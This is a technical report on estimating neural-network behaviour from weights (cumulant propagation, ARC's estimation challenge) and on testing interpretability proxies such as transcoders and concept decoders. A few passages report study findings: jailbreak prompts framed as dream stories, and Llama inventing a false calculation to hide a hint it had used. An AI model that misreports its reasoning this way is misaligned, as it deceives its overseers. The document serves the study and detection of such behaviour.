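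Much of the earlier theory of random networks concerned annealed averages. In 2016 and 2017, physicists and machine-learning researchers developed a *mean-field theory* of how signals pass through very wide networks. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, by Poole and colleagues, and *Deep information propagation*, by Schoenholz and colleagues, tracked the typical size of the signal and the correlation between the signals from two inputs. In the limit of infinite width, these few numbers form a closed summary. For example, in a ReLU network with weight variance $2/n$, the ReLU halves the mean square of the signal and the next weights double it, so the mean square stays the same from layer to layer.

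With other choices, a deep network can make all inputs look alike or push nearly identical inputs far apart. The theory helped researchers choose starting weights on the boundary between these two behaviors, where information about the input survives through more layers. But it describes all networks with the same architecture and weight variance identically, so researchers cannot use it to tell which of two such networks has the higher average output.

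Methods that follow a distribution through a particular network predate the 2026 paper. Wu and colleagues trace formulas for the mean and variance after a ReLU to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999, and covariance formulas like the one above to Wright and colleagues in 2024. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in 2022. The 2026 paper extends these methods to any order, adds corrections that make the error shrink with width, and compares them with sampling.

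### How it compares with sampling

Running one input through a layer of width $n$ takes about $n^2$ multiplications, so sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic method matches this time. A faster version stores the higher cumulants in compressed form and takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constant factors, a million samples at width 1,000 take on the order of 10¹² operations per layer, and the faster version reaches the same accuracy with on the order of 10⁹.

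For this speed-up, the target $\varepsilon$ must be at most about $1/n$ but must not shrink faster than every power of $1/n$, and the depth must stay fixed as the width grows. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, although the researchers expect it to extend to the ReLU. The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem does not bound the error for any one network.

The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the error of sampling for the same computation. With four hidden layers, their error was usually 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that some runs needed less than a hundredth as many operations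 as sampling to reach the same error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads sample points more evenly, made sampling only 1 to 10 times better.

With eight hidden layers, the version with $K = 4$ did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. Sampling's error does not grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

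These comparisons count arithmetic operations. On a graphics processor, the method was often slower than sampling, though it was still faster for networks with two hidden layers. Most of the running time went to a small share of the operations, which the researchers had written in slow, general-purpose code. They expect better code would close most of the gap, but they have not shown this.

### Rare outputs

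The cumulant method has a bigger advantage over sampling for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. At width 256, the version with $K = 3$ took about as much compute as running 5,695 samples. If the true probability is 1.8 in a million, a hundredth of 1 in 5,695, that many samples would include no crossing about 99 times out of 100, and the estimate would be zero. The cumulant method's typical error at this probability was under 30% of the true value.

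Estimating only the mean and variance from samples and reading the probability off a normal distribution, as we did for the car leaving its lane, gave worse results here than also using the third cumulant. Estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, and calculating it from the weights helped more. For probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, no method was much better than always guessing zero.

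The result is encouraging because sampling works worst for rare failures, but it depends on the low-order cumulants capturing the tails. Suppose a network had learned in training to raise one output by 6 on one input in a million. This would add only about 0.00004 to the output's variance and 0.0002 to its third cumulant. A summary made of these numbers would barely change, so the estimate could miss the response entirely.

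### Training with the estimate

Because the estimate is a smooth function of the weights, gradient descent can use it in place of an average over samples. Wu and colleagues tested this on *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a larger teacher network. The teacher had random weights and 16 neurons per layer, and the student had 8. Covariance propagation estimated the average squared difference between their outputs, and each training step reduced that estimate.

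The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One likely reason is that its weights became less random as it learned, which undermines the assumptions behind the estimate. The cumulant method's errors can also push in the same direction at every step, whereas sampling errors vary between steps and partly cancel.

ARC hopes that training of this kind could eventually reduce rare disasters. Ordinary training may never include an example of a dangerous event, so the network may never learn to avoid it. Researchers could instead estimate the event's probability from the network's weights and use gradient descent to lower that probability, even if the event had never happened.

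### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public competition to find better methods. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and return the average activation of every neuron. AIcrowd scored each program by its mean squared error on the last layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used. A minimum on that share stopped inaccurate programs from winning by using very little compute. If a program went over the budget, its prediction was replaced with zeros.

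| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The rules of the Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge allowed any method, including sampling, but the organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

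In Phase 1, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Plain sampling scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, where lower is better. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reached 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ with a fixed set of input directions spread very evenly through space. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes an entry based on cumulant propagation that scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, worse than plain sampling.

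The same team's other entry combined the two approaches and did far better, scoring 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ (jamesrahenry, 2026, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*). It ran evenly spread samples through the network and corrected the sampled average at the end using a cumulant estimate at layer 9, where such estimates are still accurate. The correction lowered the final error by about 18%.

To measure how much of the cumulant method's error comes from the summary itself, one entrant replaced the estimated means and covariances with their true values at every layer, jamesrahenry reports. This would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, ahead of all the entries above. So at least part of the problem in deep networks is that one layer's means and covariances don't fully determine the next layer's, and the errors build up over 32 layers.

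For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio $L/n$ fell from 1/8 to 1/64, which under the conjectured formula makes the error for $K = 3$ about 500 times smaller. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a one-person entry, with code written by the AI model Claude, that was around tenth place in September. It used a compressed form of the $K = 3$ method, since the version in ARC's paper would have needed 3.7 times the budget. Its mean squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for covariance propagation, and it scored about 200 times better than pure sampling.

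Each ReLU layer adds its own departure from a normal distribution, and 504aldo's program tracked these contributions separately. In a failed experiment, keeping only the four most recent ones raised the error to about 10⁻⁶. Details from early layers therefore still affected the output many layers later, instead of fading as they would in a gas. Part of the fourth-order information was easier to compress. 504aldo replaced a large table of fourth-order terms with a multiple of the covariances, using one fitted number per layer, and the error fell by about half with no extra computation.

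Phase 2 closed on 17 October. The scores above come from public leaderboards, but the prizes depend on a final run on new networks, and a participant's post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. In September it was unclear how the leading programs worked. They had slightly lower errors than 504aldo's program and used about 40% less computation, and 504aldo could not explain how. The September results show that cumulant methods easily beat plain sampling on networks of this size, but they don't establish that a cumulant method won the contest.

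### From random to trained networks

Almost everything in this section relies on the weights being random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that particular high-order cumulants may become important in a trained network, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC plans to collect this information during training. Every network starts out random, so the method works at the first step. After each training step, an algorithm would update a set of notes, which ARC calls "advice", on the structure that the step added.

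*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it, turn it into advice, use the advice to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the network to lower that estimate. One proposal is to describe the weights as random draws from a more structured distribution, but ARC does not think this works as stated.

There are only small results for trained networks so far. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who followed means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, with a separate input distribution for each digit. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) mentions progress on trained two-layer networks. Other recent successes involve random problems rather than trained networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random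 products*, for example, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) developed methods for counting the solutions of random logic formulas.

*Competing with sampling* also states the general belief behind this work, the *matching sampling principle*. For any network, there should be an explanation of its structure, roughly no longer than the list of its weights, that lets an estimator match the accuracy of sampling in the same time. The estimator must be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces the answer from the structure instead of generalising from examples. The explanation could be as hard for people to understand as the network itself.

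ARC illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The explanation would have to include any such dependence between the conditions, and finding such explanations for trained networks is still an unsolved problem.

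Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic", which makes the principle hard to prove or to give to an AI system as a task. ARC hoped to get around this with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small, precisely defined margin. Researchers could then have searched for estimators that achieve the margin. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to this conjecture, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling. The margin would have been an imperfect test for mechanistic estimators anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the network on well-chosen inputs, often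 achieve it too.

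## Simplifying a trained network and testing the result on new inputs

For trained networks, researchers can't yet calculate from the weights how much a summary loses, so they usually measure it. They simplify some of the network's activations, run the network with the simplified version in place, and see what changes. The altered copy is a *proxy model*. Building and testing one takes four steps:

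1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and record the activations at one place, such as a particular layer.
2. Compress the recorded activations, for example by keeping only a few of the directions in which they vary, or by sorting them into groups.
3. Run the network on test inputs, replacing the activations at that place with their compressed versions.
4. Compare the outputs with those of the original network.

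This needs no maximum-entropy completion, because the rest of the network turns the compressed activations into an answer. But the result depends on the test inputs. The easiest inputs to get come from the same source as the sample in the first step, and a proxy that matches the original network on those can still fail on others.

### Simplified networks for matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on *Dyck languages* and tested simplified proxies of them. Strings in these languages consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "([]){}" but not "([)]". The main language had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep, and the training set had 200,000 strings. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. The test counted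 only closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

A transformer looks back at earlier positions through *attention*. At each position it computes two lists of numbers, a *query* and a *key*. The current query and each key so far give a score, and the network turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average information from those positions. In the bracket networks, which had two layers, the first layer roughly worked out the nesting depth at each position and the second used the depth to find the right bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

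- *Singular value decomposition* finds the directions along which a set of lists varies most. They computed these directions from 1,000 training strings, kept the first few of the 32, and deleted the rest of each query and key.
- *Clustering* sorts similar lists into groups. They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest group.
- *One-hot attention* leaves the queries and keys alone but gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. It doesn't depend on any sample of data.

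They then compared each proxy with the original on several sets of 20,000 strings:

| Test set | What is new about the strings | Original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | only the types of bracket | 100% |
| Unseen structure | the pattern of opening and closing | nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | deeper nesting than in training | about 75% |

With only four directions, the proxy made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the strings with familiar structures. On unseen structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right, so the other 28 directions matter there. Strings with familiar structures tend to be short, so Friedman and colleagues tested short and long unseen structures separately, and the proxy was less accurate even on the short ones. Clustering produced the same kind of gap between familiar and unseen structures.

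The strongest directions described the nesting depth only coarsely, and one mainly encoded whether it was odd or even. The proxies therefore tended to pick a position off by an even number of steps. A proxy with eight directions made many of the original's mistakes at familiar depths, but at depths 11 and 12 it also failed in cases where the original succeeded.

One-hot attention matched the original well on every test set except the one with unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. This is probably because the original often gave the right bracket the highest weight but also gave a lot of weight to other positions. For example, suppose the right bracket scores 5 and every other position scores 1. The original makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score, so the right bracket gets 85% of the weight if there are 10 other positions but only 35% if there are 100.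 One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. Predictions based on this proxy would therefore overestimate the network's accuracy on deep nesting, whereas the four-direction proxy would lead to underestimates on new structures.

### Why the largest directions may not be the important ones

Suppose a network stores two facts in two activations. The first activation is 10 or −10, the second is 1 or −1, and the output is the sign of the second. On all familiar inputs the two activations happen to have the same sign, so every recorded pair is (10, 1) or (−10, −1). A single direction captures all the variance, and the proxy that keeps only this direction is always right on these inputs.

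A new input produces (10, −1). The closest point along the recorded direction is (9.80, 0.98), so the proxy changes the second activation from negative to positive and gives the wrong answer. It will give the wrong answer for every input on which the two signs differ.

Adding such inputs to the sample doesn't necessarily help. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction of highest variance is the first activation alone, which accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. A proxy that keeps only this direction sets the second activation to zero, even though the output depends only on that activation. An ordinary test of the outputs would now reveal the problem, but a researcher who looked only at the variance would think the summary was excellent.

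Friedman and colleagues suggest both explanations for their results. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might close some of the gaps, but a network can also represent an important feature weakly. They cite work by Lampinen and others, which found that how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is in the training data and how hard it is to compute.

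Biologists had a similar problem with the retina. Early experiments showed it simple bars and grids, which could not reveal that some of its neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### Predicting the next character of a program

The bracket languages are artificial, so Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of computer code. The training data were about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The test data included other Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

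Each layer had four *attention heads*, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. The proxies agreed with the original less often on the new languages than on Java, and this gap was statistically significant for every number of directions the researchers tried. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the surrounding code in real programs contains other clues about which bracket to close.

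The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 of 64 directions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to look for earlier occurrences of the same text and copy what came next. Averaging over all heads and characters would have hidden most of the damage, because spaces and common keywords were much less affected.

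These networks were small, and some shifts caused no problems. In a third task, which translates commands such as "turn thrice" into actions, the proxies still worked when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and longer commands produced only a small gap. Simplifying several heads at once might have produced larger gaps, but the study didn't test this.

### Replacement models for language models

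Researchers studying a large language model usually want a proxy they can interpret as well as run. One approach is to train a *transcoder*, a network that predicts the output of one of the model's MLP layers from that layer's input. (A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers.) The transcoder has far more units than the layer it imitates, but training penalises it for using many at once. These units, called *features*, often respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.

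In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built such proxies from *cross-layer transcoders*. Each feature in a transcoder can contribute to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token. Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with a transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers.

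The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, 50% agreement on these harder tokens is far below the near-perfect agreement in the bracket experiments.

Errors in each layer feed into the next. If replacing each of the test model's 17 MLP layers had an independent 96% chance of preserving the answer, replacing all 17 would preserve it only 50% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so researchers need to run the complete proxy. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing the activations for image patches in the last two layers of an image classifier changed 2.5% of its classifications, and replacing them from the first layer onwards changed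 35.2%. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs under study in an image generator and compares the finished images, because small errors can build up across layers and repeated generation steps.

### Error terms and groups made by hand

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding back the difference between each layer's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and by holding the attention weights at their original values. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a *local* replacement model and the uncorrected version the *full* one. The local model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but only because of the corrections, which would cancel transcoder errors of any size.

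The error terms contain whatever the features missed, including concepts too rare for the transcoder to have learned. Ameisen and colleagues draw the local model as a graph in which each error term can influence later features but has no inputs of its own, so the graph can't show where the missing information came from. In one example, they traced influence backwards from the output. With the cross-layer transcoder, 61% of the influence led back to the words of the prompt and 39% to error terms. When each layer had its own transcoder, only 37% led back to the prompt.

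On unusual prompts, error terms can make up most of the graph. When a request for password-stealing software used odd spelling and capitalisation, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly everything in the graph for those words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

A graph can also have too many features to read. Removing the least influential ones typically makes the graph about ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains, but hundreds of features may remain. The researchers then group features by hand into *supernodes*. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the first letter, D, mattered here. They tried automatic grouping, but no method handled every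 case they needed.

This is a second summary on top of the first, and it depends on the prompt. The differences between the three "Digital" features might matter on another prompt. The researchers also wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them, although a person would probably expect one. They did not measure how well their final diagrams reproduce the output, because they deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

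Keeping the original attention weights also leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. When the model picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct, because that happened in the attention.

### Close reconstructions and similar behaviour

Transcoders are trained to reproduce a layer's output closely, which is not quite the same as preserving the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests them against a much simpler proxy that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer, sets the others to zero, and applies a single trained linear adjustment to the result. On the language model Gemma 3 4B, the proxy reconstructed the layers' outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, yet it kept the model's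 final predictions closer to the original's. Adding more terms to the adjustment improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

Some of what transcoders capture is therefore irrelevant to the model's behaviour, at least on the text in this test. This is the same mistake as in the two-activation example, on a larger scale. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders, but they did not use the linear adjustment. Transcoders are still better for some queries. For example, they have features for many specific two-word phrases, while individual neurons almost never represent such phrases.

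Shabalin and Piotrowski also retrained transcoders from different random starting points. Of 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and about 7,600 of these closely copied a single neuron. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and fewer than half of these copied a neuron. The 98% without a match may still describe something real, but they depend on the training run, so a list of features is not a unique description of the model.

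### A proxy that learns the wrong mechanism

Even a perfect match on the training data doesn't show that a transcoder works in the same way as the layer it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates this with a network that computes absolute values, like the small network at the start of this report, but for many inputs at once. Each input $x_i$ has its own pair of neurons:

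$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these pairs. Olah then made 5% of the training data identical copies of one point $p$, whose first three inputs are 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises this point and produces the whole answer:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

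where $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. The original network has nothing of this kind. The transcoder gains from it because training penalises active features, and this point would otherwise need three of them.

The new feature can be misleading. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, it gives the right outputs for the repeated point, 1, 1 and 1. If the first input drops to 0.9, the original network's outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature on its own gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, as if each output depended on all three inputs. A researcher reading the transcoder would also wrongly conclude that the network had memorised a particular example.

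Olah proposes fixing this by comparing how the transcoder's outputs and the original's respond to small changes in the inputs. The table of these responses is called the *Jacobian*, and the training penalises differences between the two Jacobians. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature but slightly distorted some others. Olah doesn't expect or want a perfect match for real language models, because their neurons probably each take part in several unrelated computations and some of the small responses are side effects of this.

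Cross-layer transcoders can also omit steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a two-layer network with four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1. The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. The second layer computes whether both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every layer perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table and no second-layer features, so its description of the network leaves out the second step.

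One reader of the work suggested testing values other than +1 and −1, where the lookup table might fail. The test is sensible, but passing it would not prove that the mechanisms match. Proving that requires an intervention, as with the two descriptions of the small absolute-value network.

The same bias may affect real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for the language model GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way, but with features that contribute only to their own layer, did not have this imbalance. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true sequence of steps in GPT-2.

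### Measuring how far new data have moved

Transcoders learn their features from a sample of activations, so they have the same weakness as the directions in the bracket experiments. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure it geometrically. They find the main directions of the model's activations on the new data, such as text in another language, and compare them with the main directions that the transcoder can produce. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ be the matrices that project onto these two sets of directions. The *faithfulness gap* is

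$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{old}} \rVert_F,$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For example, suppose the activations are pairs of numbers and the transcoder can produce only one direction. On the new data, the activations have an average squared size of 100 along their main direction and 1 at right angles to it. A transcoder with the right direction loses 1 of the total 101. If its direction is off by 30 degrees, $\Delta$ is about 0.71, and it loses 25.75 of the 101, about a quarter. In this example, the extra loss is exactly $\frac{99}{2}\Delta^2$. Lim and colleagues prove that, in general, the extra loss lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$, provided the main directions on the new data are clearly stronger than the rest.

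They also propose repairing the transcoder by rotating its output directions towards those of the new data and then adjusting them to fit. This needs recorded activations but no labelled examples or further training. In tests on several language models, the repaired features predicted the effects of removing parts of the activations at least as well as features retrained on the new data.

The gap measures how much of the activations a description loses, so a small gap does not guarantee similar behaviour. The repair changes what each feature contributes to the output but not which inputs activate it, and Lim and colleagues warn that the feature's meaning may change. The repaired description has been fitted to the new data, so a fair test needs another set of inputs.

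### Answering questions from a short list of concepts

Some recent systems do not put the compressed activations back into the network. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead train a second model to answer questions about the first one's behaviour. This is close to Millidge's idea of a learned shortcut from the summary to the answer, except that the answers come from data instead of a completion.

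The system's *encoder* reads the activations from one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. Its *decoder*, a slightly modified copy of the same model, receives only these concepts and a question in plain English. The encoder does not receive the question, so its summary has to be useful for many questions.

Huang and colleagues trained both parts together on web text cut into segments of 16 tokens. The encoder summarised the activations on one segment, and the decoder predicted the next. They then trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about its user, such as the user's job, and kept questions about gender and age for testing. After enough training on web text, the decoder answered the test questions about as accurately as LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the activations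 without compression. A version that used a fixed, separately trained list of concepts did poorly, so learning the concepts together with the decoder mattered.

The harder tests concerned situations that the training questions did not cover:

- *Jailbreaks* are prompts that trick a model into giving information it would normally refuse to give. When the request was part of a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful subject 50% of the time. Every other method scored below 30%, including asking Llama itself. On another type of jailbreak, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the success rate, so the short list had left out important information.
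- *Secret hints* gave Llama the answer to a question about a large prime number. Asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually invented a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint much more often, but it did best without the 16-concept limit, and LatentQA came a close second.
- *Injected concepts* were patterns that the researchers added to Llama's activations. The decoder named the right concept far more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although it had never seen altered activations in training.

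People can check the decoder's answers against the list of concepts. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder about half the time gave legal liability as the reason for refusing. In 48 of the 50 cases, a concept described as relating partly to legal or formal contexts was among the most active. This is weak evidence that liability caused the refusals, because requests about crimes would probably activate legal concepts anyway. The evidence is stronger for decimal numbers, where Llama often judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Concepts related to dates were active more than 90% of the time, and earlier work had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

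*Activation oracles*, like LatentQA, read activations without a list of concepts. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that existing oracles give vague answers and sometimes make things up. Oracles are also hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer from that text. A correct answer is then weak evidence of what the original model was computing. Changes to the training made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

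An oracle's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer's activations it reads. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests whether oracles can identify which of 20 possible secret words a model is keeping, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle scored 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. A researcher who tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no secret. Further training can also make an oracle miss particular concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) calls blind spots. So if an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is poor evidence that the concept is absent from the activations.

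### Checks before relying on a proxy

Someone who wants to use a proxy to predict a network's behaviour can run several checks, most of which need only extra computing time:

- Choose the new test inputs before fitting the proxy, and include several kinds of change, such as length, language and structure. One-hot attention passed on new structures and failed only on new depths, so a single kind of new input is not enough. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise argue that correct predictions about unseen data are a main reason to trust a scientific description.
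- Compare the proxy with the original, including where the original is wrong. If both are right 75% of the time but on different inputs, they may agree only half the time.
- Replace everything the description claims to cover at once, without error terms. A proxy that works layer by layer may fail when the errors build up.
- Try a trivial replacement, such as the layer's average activation. If this already agrees with the original 95% of the time, a proxy that agrees 98% of the time has closed only three fifths of the gap. Pruning needs similar care, since *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that it can "find" circuits that were not really in the model.
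- Fit the proxy again from another random start and another sample of data. If the features change but the predictions don't, the predictions may still be useful, but the individual features are a poor guide to the mechanism.
- Report results separately for each kind of output, as with the repeated words in computer code.

The number of tests limits what we can conclude about rare failures. If a proxy gives the same output as the original on all 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that their outputs differ on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from other sources.

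Another useful check is to measure how much of the activation the proxy loses on each new input. A large loss, as with the oddly spelled request for password-stealing software, is a reason not to trust the proxy's answer. A small loss does not guarantee that the answer is right. In the two-activation example, the proxy loses only 4% of the squared size of the activation (10, −1) and still gives the wrong answer.

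## Testing the description by intervening on the network

A network that adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ might start with $x + y$, $y + z$ or $x + z$, and then add the remaining number. All three methods give the right total for every input, so we have to intervene to find out which one the network uses, as with the two descriptions of the small absolute-value network.

### Swapping one step of a sum

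Suppose we hypothesize that the network first computes $S = x + y$ and stores it in a particular group of activations. We can test this with an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. We then run it on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), and record the group's activations. Finally, we run the base input again, replacing the group's activations with the recorded ones.

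In the high-level model, the same swap changes $S$ from 3 to 9 and leaves $z$ at 3, so the predicted output is 12. If the group had no influence, the output would stay at 6, and if it stored the whole total, the output would be 15.

An output of 12 is evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out the other two ways of computing the sum. The swap would also give 12 if the group stored $y + z$ (1 + 11) or $x + z$ (2 + 10), because each source number is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. Stanford AI Lab uses a better base input, (1, 3, 5), to explain the method. With the same source, the predictions are 14 for $x + y$, 12 for $y + z$ and 13 for $x + z$.

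According to the same explanation, a network can get every answer right and still fail some of these swaps. Researchers who can retrain the network can also train it on the swaps, which pushes it towards the structure they want.

### Causal abstraction

The general condition compares two routes to the same result. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the high-level model, and let $\tau$ turn a full state of the network into values for the variables of $H$. For each intervention $i$ on the network, let $\omega(i)$ be the corresponding intervention on $H$. Then $H$ is a *causal abstraction* of $L$ if, for every input $b$ and every intervention we allow,

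$$\tau\big(L_i(b)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}(b).$$

The left side of the equation is the summary we get after intervening on the network and letting it run. The right side is the result of intervening directly on the high-level model. The coarse laws for cellular automata had to satisfy an equation of the same form, with time steps in place of interventions.

The *alignment map* specifies which activations stand for each high-level variable and how to read the variable's value from them. In the example, it links $S$ to the chosen group.

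The theory began outside AI. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) defined *exact transformation*, which requires the two routes to agree but doesn't tie a high-level variable to any particular part of the low-level model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) added stricter conditions, including *constructive* abstraction, in which each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables.

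In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to neural networks and argued for interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation with the one it has on another input, called the source input. We can make the matching change in the high-level model by running it on the source input and copying the corresponding variable. If we instead set the neuron to 7.3 by hand, it is unclear how to change the high-level model to match. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to interventions that rewrite a step of the computation instead of fixing a variable at one value. They also showed that many other methods for studying networks fit the same framework.

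### Scoring the swaps

Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the high-level model's prediction. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on locating variables in language models that used a score of this kind.

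The score is a weaker test than the equation above because, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, it uses nothing from the high-level model except the predicted answers. Suppose we add a step to our hypothesis that computes $xy$ but never uses the result, and we align this step with a neuron that has no effect on the network's output. Swapping the neuron never changes the total, just as the hypothesis predicts, so the step scores 100% even though nothing in the network computes $xy$.

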